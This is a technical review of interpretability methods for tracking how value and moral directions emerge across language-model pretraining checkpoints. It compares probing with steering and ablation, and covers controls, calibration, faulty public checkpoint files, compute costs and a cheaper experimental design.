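The exceptions are Xun and Ravulapalli and Chadha, who ran probes, steering and random controls on the same Pythia checkpoints. Their tasks involved answer formats and word pairs, so they didn't test values. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also went beyond decoding in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They tracked features across pretraining with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn one dictionary for several checkpoints. They then connected the features to performance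 on later tasks using feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a result. Their work concerns features in general, so it isn't in the table.

### Steering a different model

Qian and colleagues steered AmberChat, the chat model built from Amber, rather than any of the checkpoints they had probed. They took the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples at the checkpoint halfway through pretraining, then added this vector to AmberChat's activations. This raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 0.37 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether answers are true. A vector from AmberChat itself raised the score to 0.66.

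A direction found halfway through pretraining can therefore influence the finished chat model, but this result doesn't show whether the halfway checkpoint used that direction. The checkpoint may not have used it, just as the two-number network described earlier doesn't use its harm label, and the model may have learned to use it later in training.

Qian and colleagues also found that vectors from checkpoints with higher probe accuracy tended to improve AmberChat more. This correlation shows how well directions transfer to AmberChat. It doesn't replace the missing causal test, because the study measured the vectors' effects only on AmberChat's behavior, not on that of the checkpoints they came from.

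The comparison also lacks a random direction of the same size as a control, so some of the vector's effects could come from any large edit. Steering for truthfulness cut the share of toxic output from 9.2% to 3.6%, but it also lowered accuracy at recognizing stereotypes from 54% to 50% and at classifying sentences with altered capitalization from 58% to 52%.

### Comparing base and chat models

Yu and colleagues steered the same models whose representations they measured. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they took the average activation on short scenarios about it and subtracted the average on scenarios about breaking ordinary social conventions. In all seven base models, each resulting direction distinguished Reddit posts that people had labeled with its foundation, though the criterion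 was only an AUROC above 0.55 at the best layer.

They then steered each model by up to 20% of its typical activation norm and measured its answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to the steering strength.

That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Yu and colleagues tested every layer and kept the one with the steepest upward slope among those that passed a test for linearity. A model's output often responds almost linearly to a small edit in any direction, and a random direction should raise the score at about half of the layers. With dozens of layers to choose from, a random direction might often pass too. A better test would compare the size of the slopes with those for random directions, choosing the layer for each by the same procedure.

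Instruction tuning raised the slope in Mistral-7B from 0.13 to 2.62, so the largest dose moved answers by about half a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 points before. In the Qwen models, it reduced the slope to between a quarter and a half of its previous value. The same general kind of training therefore made Mistral easier to steer and the Qwen models harder to steer, which a probe score alone would not have revealed. However, the experiment measured answers to a questionnaire, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effects on refusals.

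### There may be no behavior to test

Early checkpoints often can't produce text that can be scored, as the studies of CrystalCoder and OLMo-3 found. Even single-token answers can be uninformative. Xun reports a complete series for four Pythia models, and at step 2,000 their answer scores had AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.517, about the same as guessing.

This is a bigger problem for ablation than for steering. If a model picks each of two options half the time regardless of the request, its choices don't depend on whether the request is harmful, so ablating a harm direction can't reduce that dependence. Steering can still push the model toward one option, so we should expect some early checkpoints to respond to steering but not to ablation, even when both experiments work properly.

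Researchers commonly get around the problem in two ways. One is to fine-tune every checkpoint before testing it, as She et al. did, but the models tested are then no longer the original checkpoints. The other is to compare the probabilities of two prewritten answers. This works at any checkpoint, but Nadaf's results on insecure code showed that those probabilities can change differently from the answers a model actually writes.

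### Every checkpoint needs calibrating

A steering dose and layer that work at one checkpoint may not work at the next, so each checkpoint may need its own calibration, which takes a lot of work. Yu and colleagues first ran each model on 10,000 web documents to find the typical activation norm at every layer, then tried seven doses at every layer. To check that steering had not damaged general ability, they gave 11 of the 14 models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU. They left out the three largest base models because testing them required too much computing.

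The best layer sometimes differed greatly between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. On MMLU, it moved from layer 18 to layer 3 in Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Reusing the base model's layer would have been fine for Llama but might have led to underestimating the effect of steering in Qwen.

The units also affect which layer looks best. If k is the change in the score per unit of edit length and r is the typical activation norm at that layer, the change per unit of relative dose (edit length divided by r) is k·r. Suppose k is 0.2 at a layer with norm 10 and 0.1 at a layer with norm 50. An edit of length 1 has twice as much effect at the first layer as at the second, but an edit of 10% of the norm moves the score by 0.2 at the first layer and 0.5 at the second. Since norms usually grow with depth, choosing by relative dose favors late layers. Yu and colleagues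 therefore chose layers by k and used relative dose to compare models.

Even when steering strength was scaled to the norm, it disrupted some checkpoints more than others. At 40% of the norm, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 5.2 percentage points on MMLU, while the instruction-tuned version stayed within 0.25 points of its original score. Early checkpoints of Apertus-8B were similarly easy to disrupt when steered toward evil.

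Recalibrating at each checkpoint solves this problem, but researchers must choose the layer and dose on one set of prompts and measure the final result on another, which adds work.

### Missing and duplicated checkpoints

Outside researchers can only study the checkpoints that developers release. When Qian and colleagues measured mutual information between Amber's activations and its inputs, it seemed to fall throughout training. They suspected they were missing an earlier rise, so they retrained the model from random weights up to the first public checkpoint, saved more checkpoints along the way, and found the rise. Few groups can afford to do this for a large model, and a rerun may not follow exactly the same path as the original.

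Public checkpoint files can also contain the wrong weights. Xun computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every checkpoint before using it. In a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B, files labeled as different checkpoints contained identical weights. Xun cites a report on the project's GitHub page that the files from step 0 to step 6,300 were the same. The files load normally and have the right size, so ordinary checks don't reveal the problem. Xun switched to a version that passed the hash check.

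A probe on the duplicated files would give a flat line up to step 6,300 and then a sudden jump. A researcher could easily report the jump as the moment a concept emerged. The supposed step-0 baseline might also come from an already trained network.

Xun describes another fault in the same version, where some files were copies of files from the same steps of a sister model trained on deduplicated data. Comparing one model's checkpoints only with each other would miss this, because the copied checkpoints still differ from step to step. Detecting the copies requires comparing hashes across models as well.

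### The cost of intervention

Consider a study of 20 checkpoints. To probe 480 sentences at each one, a researcher needs

20 × 480 = 9,600 forward passes

because a single pass gives the activations at every layer. To steer at 4 layers, with 5 doses, 3 directions, 200 prompts and 5 sampled replies per prompt, the researcher needs

20 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 200 × 5 = 1,200,000 generated replies

That is 125 replies for every forward pass in the probing study. The difference in computing is even larger because a model writes a reply one token at a time. A person or an automated grader then has to rate every reply. If one of the doses is zero, all the layers and directions at a checkpoint can share the same unedited replies, but this only reduces the total to 980,000.

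Probing many properties widens the gap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the same probe design as Reblitz-Richardson for six moral foundations at each of 16 layers, which gives 96 directions per model. Steering along all 96 with the same doses, prompts and samples would take 480,000 replies per model.

Reported computing times also differ greatly. Reblitz-Richardson needed about 6 hours on one laptop for the main experiments. Xun needed about 240 hours on a machine with two A100 GPUs, an average of 75 minutes for each of the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task. These times aren't a clean comparison of probing with steering, because Xun's largest model has 12 billion parameters and Reblitz-Richardson's has 7 billion. But Xun measured only the scores of single answers, and generating full replies would have taken longer.

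### What the researchers claim

Many probing studies are designed only to find when information becomes readable, and a probe with good baselines can show that. Reblitz-Richardson describes the onsets for moral words and moral sentences as "bounded claims about what a linear probe can recover". A study limited to such claims doesn't need an intervention.

The qualification is easy to leave out of a summary. Reblitz-Richardson gives "moral encoding emerges within the first 5% of pre-training" as an example of a sentence that would overstate the results. A reader could take it to mean that the model had begun to acquire morals, when the probe mostly had to detect morally loaded words.

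Researchers sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. Yu and colleagues conclude that they have explained "how moral values are anchored in LLM latent space", although their directions represent moral concepts and their behavioral test is a questionnaire. Reblitz-Richardson calls the causal tracing uncontrolled, but uses it in the same appendix to suggest that moral information is stored in the middle layers and used in the early ones. An edit at layer 0 changes the input to every later layer, including the middle ones, so a large effect from that edit doesn't show that the model uses moral information at layer 0.

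Labels can have the same effect. Qian and colleagues trained a "robustness" probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies in which they had randomly changed the case of some letters. High accuracy shows that Amber's activations register unusual capitalization, but not that Amber can handle it. Readers who see the probe's accuracy plotted under the heading of trustworthiness may draw a conclusion that the experiment didn't test.

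### A cheaper design

A researcher can probe every checkpoint and intervene at only a few. Nobody knows where the probe curve will rise before measuring it, but the rule for choosing checkpoints can be fixed beforehand. Let A(t) be the probe's accuracy at checkpoint t on new kinds of material, and define its progress as

g(t) = (A(t) − A(0)) / (A_max − A(0))

where A_max is the highest accuracy reached. If the probe never clearly beats its step-0 baseline, there is no rise to study. Otherwise, the researcher could intervene at the last checkpoint before g reaches 10%, the first at or above 50%, the first at or above 90%, one halfway between that point and the end, and the final one.

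On Reblitz-Richardson's transfer test for moral sentences, this rule would select roughly steps 1,000 and 3,000, one checkpoint between 5,000 and 9,000, one near 22,000, and step 36,000. OLMo-2 1B probably couldn't write coherently at the first two. It had seen only about 6 billion tokens by step 3,000, and the larger OLMo-3 7B needed about twice that many before it wrote usable text about character traits. The main behavioral test should therefore be a choice between two given options, which works at every checkpoint, with written replies added once they are coherent.

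At each chosen checkpoint, the researcher could test five directions: the probe's direction, the difference in averages and three random ones. Steering up, steering down and ablating at two layers gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 edits, plus one unedited run. With 200 prompts and one reply to each, the total is

5 × 31 × 200 = 31,000 replies

which is less than 3% of the full design. Calibration and coherence checks would add to this.

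Taking one reply per prompt instead of five loses less precision than it might seem. For n prompts with m replies each, the variance of the average is

(B + W/m) / n

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between replies to the same prompt. If B and W are equal, going from five replies to one increases the standard error by only 29%. Keeping five replies but using 40 prompts instead of 200 would save just as much and more than double the standard error.

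The smaller design still can't detect subtle effects. When a model picks an option about half the time, the difference between two independent conditions with 200 replies each has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually narrows this margin, but the researcher should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter and add prompts if the margin is too wide to detect it.

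Researchers should also fix the doses, layers, random controls, coherence threshold and main outcome before the main runs, using separate prompts for calibration. Xun fixed the procedure in advance and still got null results that are hard to interpret, because the edits may have been too small. A positive control would help, such as steering toward the token for one of the two options at the same layers and doses. If even that doesn't change the model's choice, the experiment isn't sensitive enough for a null result on the value direction to mean much.

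Suppose ablation has no effect at the checkpoint where the probe reaches 90% of its gain but a clear effect at the final checkpoint. The researcher can then test the checkpoint halfway between the two and keep halving the interval. With seven untested checkpoints in the interval, three more tests of 6,200 replies each would locate the change, provided the effect persists once it appears.
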